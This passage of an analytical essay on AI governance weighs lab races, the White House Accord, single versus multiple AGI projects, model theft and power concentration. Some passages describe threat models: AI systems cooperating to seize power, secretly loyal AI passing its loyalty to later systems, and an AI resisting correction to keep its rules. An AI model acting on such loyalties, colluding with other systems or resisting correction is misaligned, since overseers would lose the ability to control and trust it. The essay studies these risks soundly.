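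A lone developer's mistakes could also spread further. If every important AI system came from one company, they might all have the same hidden flaw. The systems a government relied on to detect a rogue AI might then fail in the same way as the rogue AI. Systems from different developers could check one another, but today's developers use similar methods and data, so their models may still share many weaknesses.

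A monopolist would also ignore some of the harm it might do. Suppose a delay costs 2 and reduces the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. Three developers would each lose 33 in a catastrophe, and the rest of the world would lose 10,000. Each developer alone would value the delay at 0.33. If the three merged, the new company would value it at about 1, which is still less than the cost, so it would not delay. The delay is worth 100 to the rest of the world. The merger removes the hazard externality among the three developers, but not the much larger one on everyone else. A government might count more of that harm than a company would, depending on whom it answered to.

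### One developer or one rule

A common rule could remove the pressure to race without creating a monopoly. In Gan's formula, a single lab would accept delay on the same terms as three labs under a common rule, because both arrangements remove the contest and the hazard externality among labs. His results therefore support coordination but give no reason to prefer a merger. Separate labs could still test each other's models, try different approaches to safety and compete for customers. A government could also make the rule stricter than the labs would choose, to account for harm to outsiders.

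A single developer has the advantage of needing no agreement with rivals. An agreement among several labs would need enforcement, because if all of them obeyed, each would have an equal chance of developing transformative AI first, and any lab could improve its chances by secretly speeding up. Inspectors would have to find out how each lab uses its computing power, which is harder than counting its chips. If the labs merged, no one would have to check whether they were breaking an agreement with each other, though the merged company would still need supervision for every other reason.

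A voluntary promise by one careful lab is a poor substitute for either. In Gan's baseline, if one of three labs slowed to the pace of the common rule, the others would cut the share of their computing power used for research only from 50 to 35 per cent. The risk would fall from 75 to 57 per cent, about a quarter of the reduction a rule for everyone would bring. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful. In their model, as UChicago Harris explains it, a firm that convinces its rivals it will go slowly leads them to slow down too. Gan's model gives the same result only when the prize for winning is large enough relative to what every surviving lab keeps.

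Competition law complicates a common rule among companies, because an agreement to develop more slowly may look like an agreement to restrict output. American law already judges some joint research ventures and technical standards by their overall effects instead of banning them outright, and Gan argues for separating limits on the pace of research from agreements about prices. But companies that meet to discuss the pace of research could easily start discussing prices. A common rule is meant to make concentration unnecessary, but one that imposed high fixed costs could create some concentration by protecting the largest developers from newcomers.

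### The calls for pacing and the White House Accord

In January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor also paused. He said, "I think so." According to *Racing to Ruin*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that this would be better for the world but said that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. In September, Amodei called for "pacing the frontier", or slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Hassabis, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI soon supported the idea. Fudenberg and Koh report that more than 1,300 computer scientists also signed a letter asking the American government to back an international effort to develop the necessary tools.

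Firms might make these statements because they are caught in a race they would rather not run, or because they are in the lead and want regulation to protect them from newcomers, as some critics of the proposals suspect. The companies' stated preferences are weaker evidence of their motives than what they agree to do.

On 29 September, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the chip company Nvidia, together with OpenAI's president, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, the one-page text says each company is to monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent auditor, and appoint a board committee to oversee the results. The companies will also meet regularly to develop standards.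 President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. The heads of Microsoft and the chip company AMD attended the meeting with Trump but did not sign.

The accord includes no limit on speed. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Leaders who had recently spoken in favour of a joint slowdown met and signed an agreement that leaves each of them free to go as fast as before. This fits the view that companies find it very hard to slow down voluntarily. The accord is an imperfect test of that view, however, because the leaders' host wanted rapid development, and an agreement on safety checks might be a first step towards something stricter.

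The audits could still reduce the danger. In Gan's model, raising the share of computing power that every lab devotes to safety from 5 to 25 per cent lowers the risk of a race from 75 to 53.6 per cent. The labs undo part of the gain by racing harder, because safer AI makes speed less dangerous. No one knows how much the accord will raise that share.

The accord also does little to help companies trust each other's restraint. It doesn't require them to publish audit results, so a company may not learn that a rival has built a much stronger system until the rival releases it. Fudenberg and Koh's work suggests that whether pacing lasts could depend on how promptly companies get this information. Signatories might eventually share it at their regular meetings, but those would not include developers who did not sign, including every Chinese one. The accord allows for its measures to become law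 later, which would make the audits compulsory, but each company would still choose its own speed.

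## Would one national or international AI project be better than several?

The White House Accord leaves American AI development to several competing companies. Two years earlier, on 19 November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which studies relations between the two countries for Congress, published an annual report recommending what sounded like a very different approach. According to MeriTalk, the first of its 32 recommendations was a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Hyperdimensional's *Questions Unasked and Unanswered* notes that the commission set a high bar for AGI by requiring it to match or exceed people in every cognitive field.

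The original Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, was so secret that Harry Truman learned of it only after he became president. The commission had a looser arrangement in mind, stressing partnerships between government and companies but giving no specific plan for investment, according to Tong's *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*. Michael Kuiken, one of the commissioners, said in Axios' *US China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025) that the work would have to go through contracts with AI companies, and that the commission had left the details to the executive branch. Such contracts could fund either a single project or several companies that keep competing.

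At the end of 2026, America's frontier developers are still separate companies. A sudden advance in AI or a crisis with China could revive the idea of merging them, and governments might then have little time to decide what kind of project they wanted.

### The race with China

In an essay for Forethought, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson examine how a single Western AI project would affect racing, model theft and the concentration of power. Merging the AI companies would end the race among them, but it would also end their competition on safety. Regulation might restrain the companies without a merger.

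The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Hadshar and Davidson point out that faster American development could allow more caution, because a country with a larger lead can pause for longer without falling behind. Pooling all the West's AI chips might produce such a lead. But China might respond by merging its own developers, and a large government project might be slow.

Suppose the West is 24 months from AGI and China is 31 months away, which is roughly the gap some current estimates suggest.

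| | West reaches AGI | China reaches AGI | Western lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate Western companies | 24 months | 31 months | 7 months |
| One project, West 25% faster | 19.2 months | 31 months | 11.8 months |
| One project, both sides 25% faster | 19.2 months | 24.8 months | 5.6 months |
| One project, West 25% slower | 32 months | 31 months | −1 month |

In the second row, the West could pause for almost a year without falling behind. China still arrives after 31 months, so the West has the same total time as before but can spend more of it testing a nearly finished system. Hadshar and Davidson think safety work is especially valuable between human-level AI and superintelligence. In the third row, the lead shrinks even though China speeds up by no more than the West does.

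Besides bureaucracy, the West might be slowed by having fewer teams, which might produce fewer new ideas. China might also try to obstruct the project, for example by blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. Even with a large lead, the project might not pause, because a government that had justified it as a way to beat China could find it politically hard to stop just before winning.

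### Theft under one project or several

A stolen model could help China catch up, or reach criminals and terrorists. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, wrote that no AI company met the third of RAND's five security levels, at which a developer could probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal staff. Protecting a model from states requires the fourth or fifth level.

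A thief who wants a frontier model needs to find only one poorly defended developer. If three companies each had an independent 20 per cent chance of having a model stolen, the chance of at least one theft would be 49 per cent. A single project with the same security would have a 20 per cent chance, and a government might protect it better than any company could protect itself.

But a single project would also attract more determined attacks, and might attract them sooner, before its defences were ready. If this raised its chance of losing a model to 50 per cent, the advantage would disappear. A project much larger than all the companies it replaced could also have more staff and buildings to protect than they did.

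Hadshar and Davidson think the American government could in principle secure several companies, either by protecting them itself or by requiring them to pay for protection. They expect a merger to protect better against ordinary thieves than against China, which has great resources and would have a stronger motive to steal from a project designed to beat it. On this view, better security is a reason to centralise mainly for people who worry about terrorists and criminals, and less so for people who want to preserve the American lead.

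### How a merger would concentrate power

A single project would have more resources than any one company has now, and no Western rival to expose its abuses. It could keep its best systems for itself. It would probably also work more closely with the White House, since a president has time to deal with one project but not five. Closer contact could improve oversight, but it would also make the project less independent of the government, removing one of the checks on both.

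The difference would be smaller if the industry was going to shrink to one or two companies anyway. Careful design could help too. The government could let many companies adapt the project's models and compete to sell them, and the law could forbid the project from buying media companies or lobbying politicians. Hadshar and Davidson doubt that such limits would last. A monopoly can withhold its best products without losing business to competitors, so the rules would hold only as long as the government wanted them to. They most fear that a small group could use the project to seize power permanently.

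Some people who share these worries still favour an early merger, because they think one is inevitable and want it to be well designed. Hadshar and Davidson accept that rising training costs will reduce the number of developers, but not necessarily to one. If developing AGI costs each company 100 and the market is worth 250, two companies splitting the market equally would earn 125 each and make a profit, while three would earn about 83 each and make a loss. To stop the leader from pulling too far ahead, the government could make it sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power used for its best model.

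Nationalisation would also be difficult. Belfield estimates that buying the AI companies at market price would cost trillions of dollars and expects strong legal and political opposition to seizing them. The American government already controls much of what its defence contractors do without owning them.

### A tentative verdict against centralising

Hadshar and Davidson conclude that it is very unclear whether a single project would be better or worse than several, and that nobody should be confident it would be better. Their best guess is that it would be worse, because the extra concentration of power probably outweighs the other effects. They say they could be wrong if only a single project can be made secure, if regulation can't restrain separate companies, or if China has too few chips to respond to an American merger.

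Whether a merger is worthwhile also depends on how likely AI is to escape human control. Hadshar and Davidson put the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 per cent. Suppose a merger would cut that risk by a fifth but add 4 percentage points to the risk of a permanent dictatorship, and that the two outcomes are equally bad. The merger would do harm if the risk from misaligned AI starts at 10 per cent, because it would remove only 2 points, but it would be worthwhile if the risk starts at 40 per cent, because it would remove 8. Two people could therefore agree about the political risks of a single project and still disagree about whether to create one. Hadshar and Davidson doubt that a merger would reduce the risk from misaligned AI much, mainly because they expect it to intensify the race with China.

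Supporters of merging often reply that more projects mean more chances for someone to build a dangerous system. This would be true even if nobody were racing. Suppose a planned system is too dangerous to build, and each developer has an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that somebody builds it is 10 per cent with one developer and 41 per cent with five, because only one of them has to misjudge it. This problem is known as the unilateralist's curse.

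Regulation could also remedy the curse without a merger. Hadshar and Davidson suggest that separate developers could be required to get a central regulator's approval before training much more capable AI. If the regulator also had an independent 10 per cent chance of misjudging the system, the risk with five developers would fall to about 4 per cent, lower than with one unsupervised project. This advantage depends on the regulator's independence, because a regulator that relied on the developers for evidence would tend to repeat their mistakes.

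Another reply is that centralising might slow AI down greatly, which people who fear losing control of it would welcome. They have more reason to welcome it if Chinese developers rely heavily on American research and on training their models with American models' outputs, because a slower West would then slow China too. If Chinese developers would progress at the same speed regardless, a slow Western project would let them take the lead. The evidence on how followers catch up suggests some reliance on American work, but nobody knows how fast China would advance alone.

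### What an American race could set off

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that a national project to reach AGI first could end in defeat, war or the loss of human control over AI.

At most one country can win a race to superintelligence, and it might not be the United States. If China has not decided whether to race, a declared American project could also push it to do so. Rendall and colleagues find little public evidence that China is trying to reach superintelligence first, and the secrecy and strict controls of the nuclear arms race are largely absent. The American government has not consistently acted as if it were racing either, since it has repeatedly loosened its limits on chip exports and allowed Nvidia to ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Public behaviour is imperfect evidence, however,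 because governments can hide such projects, as the United States did with the Manhattan Project.

Uncertainty about who is ahead could lead to war. Governments can count missiles and aircraft, but they can't easily measure what a rival's AI can do, so both sides might expect to win. Fear of falling behind could also lead governments to let AI make decisions about nuclear weapons. The Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent, since it automated part of the decision to launch.

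Rendall and colleagues are less sure that a country would attack a rival's AI programme to stop it from gaining a decisive lead. Many politicians still regard superintelligence as science fiction, and the United States and China both have nuclear weapons. Politicians might change their minds, though, if they saw an intelligence explosion under way. The United States accepted some risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and China might do the same if it expected to become permanently weaker.

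Unlike past arms races, an AI race carries the danger of loss of control. A race leaves less time for safety research and encourages secrecy, which makes it harder for the United States and China to work on safety together. Aschenbrenner argued in *Situational Awareness* that a healthy American lead would help, because the country could use part of that lead to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues reply that this assumes China would not attack first and the American government would want to use its lead that way. They see little sign that the Trump administration is concerned about whether superintelligence would be aligned.

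*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the rivalry mathematically. In the simplest version, the two countries would grow fastest if they cooperated, but each does better by sabotaging the other. The possibility of new weapons or a first strike makes the conflict worse. Cooperation becomes possible when the model includes growing dangers that both countries share.

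Shared danger can make cooperation the better choice. Suppose two countries each get 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both sabotage. If only one sabotages, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. A country then gets 1 point more by sabotaging than by cooperating, whatever the other does. Now suppose each act of sabotage also makes a catastrophe more likely, which lowers both countries' expected scores by 2 points. Sabotaging now gives a country 1 point less than cooperating, whatever the other does. Tan's example had the opposite result because neither side's choice changed the danger.

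Even rivals that can't agree to slow down can share safety research, since neither wants the other to lose control of a superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues point out that during the Cold War the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Several companies could share safety methods just as a single project could.

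### Who decides, and who can stop them?

AI development could be centralised in ways other than a purely national project. In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), MacAskill proposes a project that several governments own jointly. Belfield favours a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), Bostrom would leave development to one or more companies whose shares people and governments around the world could buy. Hadshar and Davidson suggest limiting a central project to safety testing and pre-training, the stage in which a model learns general abilities from huge amounts of data. Private companies would then adapt and sell its models.

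| Design | Who decides | Who can stop it | What outsiders get |
|---|---|---|---|
| National project | The host government | Its own legislature and courts | Whatever the host chooses to share |
| International project | The United States on most matters, a large majority on major ones | Founding members, using kill switches | Cheap access and some equity, if they stop training frontier models |
| Allied partnership | The United States, after consulting its partners | Partners can weaken it by leaving | Advanced chips, if they accept certified regulation |
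| Open investment | Managers and shareholders | The host government | The right to buy shares |
| Pre-training only | The project for basic models, companies for products | The government that runs the project | Products from competing companies |

**MacAskill's international project** takes its structure from Intelsat, a consortium of governments that built a satellite network and gave members votes largely in proportion to their investment. He suggests nine founders: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would have 52 per cent of the votes, enough to win any ordinary decision alone. Major decisions, such as what values to give the AI and when to deploy it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

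The other eight founders would hold 15 per cent between them, bringing the founders' total to 67 per cent, barely more than two-thirds. If even one sizeable founder objected, the United States would need votes from other countries. It would also need the support of at least five other founders. The rest of the world, with only 48 per cent, could therefore limit what the United States did with AGI but could not pass a major decision against its wishes.

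Written rules might not restrain a country that already had AGI on its territory. MacAskill would therefore put half the data centres outside the United States and give the leaders of every founding country access to kill switches. If the technology allows, each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model weights, and two-thirds of the founders would have to agree before anyone could decrypt them. These measures could stop the United States from seizing the project. They would be less effective if it secretly built replacement data centres and kept the engineers who knew how to train another model.

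Countries outside the project would receive benefits if they stopped training frontier models, and would lose all AI-related trade if they refused. China could join, though not as a founder. It would have to give up its own frontier development in return for a minority vote in a project that its main rival dominated. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan partly because it faced a similar choice.

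MacAskill would also have the project pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt. AGI would arrive sooner, but he would accept that to gain a lead large enough to allow pauses. If China also sped up, the world would have less time to prepare and the project's lead might not grow, as in the third row of the earlier table.

MacAskill tentatively considers an international project the best feasible option, whereas Hadshar and Davidson lean against a single Western one. They disagree less than it seems. Several governments would restrain one another, a check that a purely American project would lack. But when MacAskill compares an international project with well-regulated private companies, concentration of power is still among his main worries about it. He also thinks that governments are more likely to create such a project if American leaders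 expect an intelligence explosion, but that those leaders probably won't.

**Belfield's allied partnership** would leave final decisions to the American government, but allies would contribute money, chips, electricity and researchers, and could withdraw them if they objected. Dutch and East Asian companies are essential to making advanced chips, so a threat to leave would give allies some influence. The threat would be less credible from countries that depend on the United States for defence.

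Belfield uses his own judgement to rank private, national and allied projects on seven qualities. The allied project comes first for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding rivalry and resistance to misuse, second for security, and last for feasibility. One argument for ranking it first on peacefulness is that a president couldn't easily hide plans for a surprise attack from several allies and companies. But China might find an allied project more threatening than a purely American one, because it would bring together nearly everyone who can make advanced chips and so could build a larger lead.

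**Bostrom's open investment model** is closest to the present situation. It could involve several companies or just one, and Bostrom takes no position on which is better. The host government would regulate the companies and could block dangerous systems, but would promise not to nationalise them. Foreign governments, even rivals, could buy shares up to a limit of perhaps 20 per cent per country. Bostrom hopes that rivals with a stake in success would have less reason to race or sabotage, and that rich and powerful investors would defend the companies' property rights.

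He argues that this would spread ownership more widely than an American state project, which would exclude about 96 per cent of the world's people. He puts the Gini index of such a project at 0.96 and that of worldwide share ownership at roughly 0.90 to 0.92, where 0 means perfect equality and 1 means one person has everything. Both are extremely unequal, but they concentrate power in different groups, since American citizens each have one vote while shareholders have influence in proportion to their wealth.

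Shareholders can also have little control. In Bostrom's example, ordinary shares carry one vote each and special shares carry 1,000. If foreigners held 10,000 ordinary shares and the founders held 100 special ones, the foreigners would receive 99 per cent of the profits but cast only 9 per cent of the votes. That might satisfy a pension fund, but it would do little to reassure a rival government that feared an attack. Bostrom accepts that China might continue its own projects even if it owned many shares.

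The host government's promises also conflict. It needs to convince investors that it won't seize the company, and everyone else that it will stop the company if its AI becomes dangerous. It could try to keep both promises by limiting itself to safety rules, but during an intelligence explosion it might have to act within days, and investors would find it hard to tell a safety order from a seizure.

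**A pre-training-only project** would let one body build the strongest base models and set the pace of the most expensive stage of training, while customers could still choose among many companies selling the models. This division has become harder to maintain since Hadshar and Davidson proposed it, because developers now get much of their models' ability from reinforcement learning after pre-training, and companies could keep racing at that stage. If the government moved that work into the project too, the companies would have little left to do. Whoever ran the project would also still see its strongest models before anyone else.

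None of these designs would end the race by itself. Intelsat did not stop the Soviet Union and its allies from building a rival network, Intersputnik. A joint AI project would have a monopoly only if other countries agreed to stop their own projects or couldn't get enough chips to continue them.

### Does centralisation determine who gains?

In the RAND report *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025) describe eight possible futures, which they revised after interviewing 26 experts. They call the degree of centralisation "a crucial determinant" of the geopolitical outcome, yet each of their four outcomes occurs both when one actor leads and when several do.

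| | United States gains | Its adversaries gain | Both lose power | Development stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several actors | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | Cold War 2 | The Wild Frontier | The Corked Bottle |
| One actor | The New '90s | Authoritarian Advantage | The AGI Coup | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

Pavel and colleagues chose dramatic possibilities over probable ones and wrote a scenario for every cell, so the grid can't show how likely any outcome is. It is more useful for comparing the assumptions behind scenarios in the same row. In "The New '90s", American companies and their government keep the technology from rivals and manage its effects at home. In "Authoritarian Advantage", AI makes surveillance cheaper and gives dictators the honest advice that, as Wintrobe observed, frightened subordinates withhold, while democracies struggle with unemployment and disinformation.

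"Mushroom Cloud Computing" starts from an American lead much like the one in "The New '90s", but China decides it can't accept permanent weakness and turns to force, perhaps against Taiwan. The same American success could bring either dominance or war, depending on how China responds. In futures with several actors, a few states can control AGI if it stays expensive, but terrorists and criminals can build it too if it becomes cheap, as in "The Wild Frontier".

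In the scenario "The AGI Coup", AI systems cooperate and take power from people. Pavel and colleagues list it among the scenarios with one actor, but it begins with a few companies racing to build and deploy AGI, and their safeguards fail partly because the companies hurry. A single project might have had time to build better safeguards.

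## How much depends on who dominates and what limits them?

Most Western readers would much rather live in Pavel and colleagues' scenario "The New '90s" than in "Authoritarian Advantage", although one actor leads in AI in both. People who want the United States to win the race often argue similarly that if some country is going to dominate, it should be a democracy. Others reply that a democracy whose leaders controlled superintelligence might not stay democratic, and that nobody should hold so much power unless someone else can stop them.

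### The case for a democratic lead

Aschenbrenner argues in *Situational Awareness* that a dictator with superintelligence could impose his will on other countries and use robot police and soldiers to make his rule at home permanent. Aschenbrenner accepts that China's government might use such power responsibly abroad. But he is unwilling to rely on that because of the government's record, which includes the mass detention of Uyghurs and the suppression of Hong Kong.

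He prefers democracies partly for their values, but also because he says he doesn't know what the right values are and therefore trusts systems that allow experiments, competition and the correction of errors. He also wants the United States to use its lead to enforce safety rules worldwide, much as it once offered help with peaceful nuclear technology to countries that gave up nuclear weapons. Amodei has expressed a similar hope. In an essay quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), he imagines democracies turning superior AI into a durable advantage and bringing about an "eternal 1991", named after the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

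MacAskill thinks American and Chinese hegemony would plausibly lead to futures of different value, even in the very long run. For example, if one system let people argue and change course while the other didn't, the two could grow more different over centuries.

A democracy might lose this advantage by centralising AI in order to win. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us* (2026) argues that the United States can beat China at the frontier but not at centralisation, because an authoritarian government faces no domestic penalty for concentrating power. This poses a problem for Aschenbrenner, who expected the American government to end up running an AGI project. He trusts the United States because of its competition and experiment, and a single secret project would have little of either.

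### The case against trusting anyone

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) agree that a world led by a liberal and democratic United States would be better than one led by China or Russia, but they doubt that the United States would remain so. If superintelligence gave its owner a decisive advantage over foreign armies, it would also give the few people who controlled it a decisive advantage over everyone else in their own country. Those people might be a company's managers, a project leader or part of the national security establishment, and democracy would depend on their goodwill and competence.

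Katzke and Futerman draw here on *Bounding Power*, a 2024 article by Daniel Deudney and Devanshu Singh that examines superintelligence through republican constitutionalism, the tradition of protecting the public by limiting what rulers can do. Courts, elections and separate branches of government work only if a ruler can't overpower them. Katzke and Futerman find it hard to imagine effective limits on superintelligence. If there were none, the best possible outcome would be enlightened despotism, which the American founders were trying to avoid.

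Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *AI, centralization, and the One Ring*, objects to such power even if its owner is kind. He compares a single successful AGI project to the ring in Tolkien's *The Lord of the Rings*, which wise characters refuse because they fear what it would do to them. The project would suddenly disempower every other country, organisation and person without their agreement, which he considers wrong whatever happens next. It would also leave them at its owner's mercy, a point he borrows from the philosopher Philip Pettit, who defines freedom as the absence of domination, so that a slave with a benevolent master is still unfree.

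Cotton-Barratt also suggests how power corrupts. Most people have both good and bad desires, and society rewards them for acting on the good ones. Because it is hard to hide bad motives all the time, these rewards gradually change what people want as well as what they do. A person with enough power no longer needs anyone's approval and rarely hears criticism, so their bad desires can grow more easily. Jones and Olken found no sign that economic growth suffers the longer a leader stays in office, but growth is a poor measure of character. Cotton-Barratt says his essay is deliberately one-sided and accepts that a single project may still be unavoidable or the best option.

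A simple calculation shows what the two camps disagree about. Suppose a world led by a democracy that keeps its limits is worth 100, and a world under an unchecked ruler of any nationality is worth 20. Let *w* be the chance that the democracy wins and *s* the chance that it stays democratic afterwards. The expected value is

20 + 80*ws*.

If *w* is 80 per cent and *s* is 90 per cent, the result is 77.6. Raising *w* by one percentage point adds 0.72, and raising *s* by one point adds 0.64, so winning deserves slightly more attention. If *s* is only 40 per cent, raising *w* by a point adds 0.32 and raising *s* by a point still adds 0.64, so effort does the most good when it goes towards the lower chance. Aschenbrenner worries more about *w*, and Katzke and Futerman worry more about *s*.

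Some policies raise one probability and lower the other. A secret national project that raised *w* from 80 to 90 per cent but cut *s* from 90 to 75 per cent would reduce the expected value from 77.6 to 74. The calculation assumes that an unchecked American ruler would be as bad as an unchecked Chinese one, which many people would dispute. It also leaves out outcomes in which nobody dominates.

MacAskill would prefer such a world. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), he recommends preventing any single country from becoming hegemonic, not just autocracies, because even democracies could become autocratic once they no longer need human workers and soldiers. For instance, America's democratic allies could build more of their own data centres and advanced chip factories to gain bargaining power early in an intelligence explosion. He warns that such measures could also intensify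 an international arms race.

### Do worse people win absolute power?

Cotton-Barratt suggests that power tends to go to those who are willing to act unethically, because they have more ways to win, and that an organisation likely to become very powerful will attract people who want to control it. He offers no data, but the effect could be large. If 5 per cent of contenders for power are ruthless, and they are three times as likely as the others to survive each round of the struggle, a contender who survives three rounds has a 59 per cent chance of being ruthless. If they are only 1.2 times as likely to survive each round, that chance is 8 per cent.

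Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth, because dictators don't take personality tests. The psychologists Frederick Coolidge and Daniel Segal had experts fill in questionnaires about Hitler and Kim Jong-il as if describing a patient. The results suggested severe personality disorders, but the profile of Kim relied on a single South Korean psychiatrist. The political scientists Alessandro Nai and Emre Toros used a larger survey, in which experts rated politicians around the world who had recently stood in elections. The autocrats seemed less agreeable and more narcissistic than the other politicians. But the experts already knew how these leaders had behaved in office, so their ratings may partly reflect how power had changed the autocrats or whether the experts liked their policies. The sample also contained few autocrats, and none who had come to power without ever facing an election.

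Experiments with ordinary people avoid some of these problems. Samuel Bendahan and colleagues let participants divide money between themselves and a group they led. Leaders with more followers and more freedom of choice took more at the group's expense. Leaders who had scored well on a test of honesty behaved better at first, but not for long. The stakes were tiny compared with those of governing a country, and the leaders would never need their followers' help again.

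Two studies of students suggest that whether public jobs attract dishonest people depends on the institution. In Bangalore, Rema Hanna and Shing-Yi Wang paid students according to the dice rolls they reported. Those who seemed to have cheated were more likely to want government jobs. Sebastian Barfort and colleagues found the opposite in Denmark, where corruption is rare and dishonest students preferred the higher pay of private companies. If jobs attract dishonest people when they reward dishonesty, unchecked control of superintelligence might attract the most dishonest candidates.

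A future hegemon might win differently from past dictators, though, by running the company with the best researchers rather than by killing rivals. The company's founder might still take unusual risks and enjoy control, and people close to such founders have worried about that. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) recounts that in 2017 OpenAI co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever urged Elon Musk not to give the company a structure in which he could "become a dictator if you chose to".

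### Rulers who no longer need people

Even the harshest rulers have needed soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom could refuse to obey. In March 1920, rebel troops occupied Berlin and declared Wolfgang Kapp chancellor of Germany. Civil servants would not carry out his orders, workers went on strike, and he gave up within a week. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners ordered an elite KGB unit to storm the Russian parliament building in Moscow. The unit's commanders refused, and the coup collapsed after three days.

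Refusal works only if enough people join in. In 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The army replaced and imprisoned him, and the attack went ahead.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this check by replacing the people whose help a coup needs. They identify three risk factors:

- **Loyalty to one person.** Military or government AI might obey a head of state or a company's chief executive instead of the law. An officer who receives an illegal order can refuse it, but an AI trained to obey its leader would carry it out.
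- **Secret loyalty.** An AI might appear to serve the public while secretly serving whoever had tampered with its training. If it then helped to build later systems, it could pass the loyalty on to them.
- **Exclusive access.** A small group might have much stronger AI than anyone else, and use it for strategy, cyberattacks or weapons development before others knew what it could do.

A dictator would usually depend on the first, but someone inside an AI company could use either of the others without holding public office.

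AI could also reduce the uncertainty about who will obey. Suppose a coup needs ten army units, each with an independent 20 per cent chance of refusing. The chance that all ten obey is about 11 per cent. If copies of one AI model run all ten units, then in effect they all obey or all refuse. With the same 20 per cent chance of refusal, the coup goes ahead 80 per cent of the time. Human soldiers' decisions aren't independent either, since they watch what other units do, but that has often helped mutinies spread.

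A reader commenting on *On the Baker-Anthropic Conversation, Power Acquisition and Escape Velocity* adds that copies of the same AI can probably coordinate much better than different people can. Large organisations have usually become harder to manage as they grew, which has limited their power, but a hegemon with AI staff might not have this problem. Wintrobe found that a dictator's subordinates are afraid to report bad news, and AI staff would not have that fear either. Past regimes are therefore a poor guide in two respects, because a future one could be more competent and much harder to remove.

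AI systems that could refuse illegal orders might restore the lost check. In *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill proposes requiring AI to follow the law and refuse to help with a coup, testing it for hidden loyalties, and adopting security measures that restrict even senior executives. He also proposes that armed forces buy AI from several companies and answer to more than one branch of government. In the example of the ten army units, using five different models would make it much more likely that at least one model refused, provided that they didn't share the same flaw.

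Someone still has to decide what the AI counts as illegal. Forethought expects that the governing board of the first AGI project would by default have the final say where the AI's rules were unclear, and could also change the rules. An AI that reliably refused to help its makers seize power would protect everyone, but it would have to resist correction by the people responsible for its safety if they tried to remove this rule. Safety researchers usually want AI to accept correction, in case its training has gone wrong. Requiring independent approval for any change to the rules might satisfy both aims, if the approvers really were independent.

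### Could AI make a ruler wiser?

A secure ruler with honest and brilliant advisers might govern better than anyone in history. He wouldn't need to repress people out of fear, and he might have time to think about what is good. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, reports that a surprising number of people who read early drafts believed even a global dictator would have a good chance of working out what makes the future valuable and then achieving it.

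Moorhouse and MacAskill are sceptical that advisers would correct rulers' mistaken aims. Advisers help only if rulers want to learn that their aims are wrong, and politicians today mostly choose advisers who share their worldview. People may also reject what they would conclude after long reflection. For example, a man who suspects that countless years of thinking about ethics would make him want to spend his money on strangers will probably still buy his partner a birthday present.

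People with different values may not reach the same conclusions even after long reflection. Two people who start at the same place will still be close together after each walks ten metres, but they could be very far apart after a hundred miles. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that, similarly, people agree as much as they do partly because almost nobody has reflected for long. People also agree on the value of health and wealth because these are useful for nearly every purpose. Once a society has plenty of both, its members have to decide what to use them for, and they may disagree about that.

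Their main argument covers both the case where some moral truths don't depend on what anyone thinks and the case where none exist. If there are such truths, most people would probably find them strange, and people might understand them but refuse to act on them. If there are none, nothing ensures that people who start from different values will end up agreeing. Even two utilitarians, who both want as much happiness as possible, could disagree about which experiences are best and what kind of mind should have them.

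Great wealth may not make a ruler generous. Billionaires hold about $16 trillion. At a 5 per cent return, they could give away some $800 billion a year without touching the capital, but they give about $50 billion, or 6 per cent of that. One person can enjoy only so much, which might make a ruler more willing to give, but he might also want things that have no natural limit, such as more galaxies than a rival or more shrines to himself.

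The political scientist Daniel Treisman examined democratisation since 1800 and concluded that rulers' deliberate choices to share power could explain at most a third of cases. In about two-thirds, rulers lost control through mistakes they made while trying to keep it, such as calling an election they expected to win. Good AI advice would help a ruler avoid these mistakes, so it could prevent the most common kind of transition from dictatorship to democracy, even if it also improved his economic policy.

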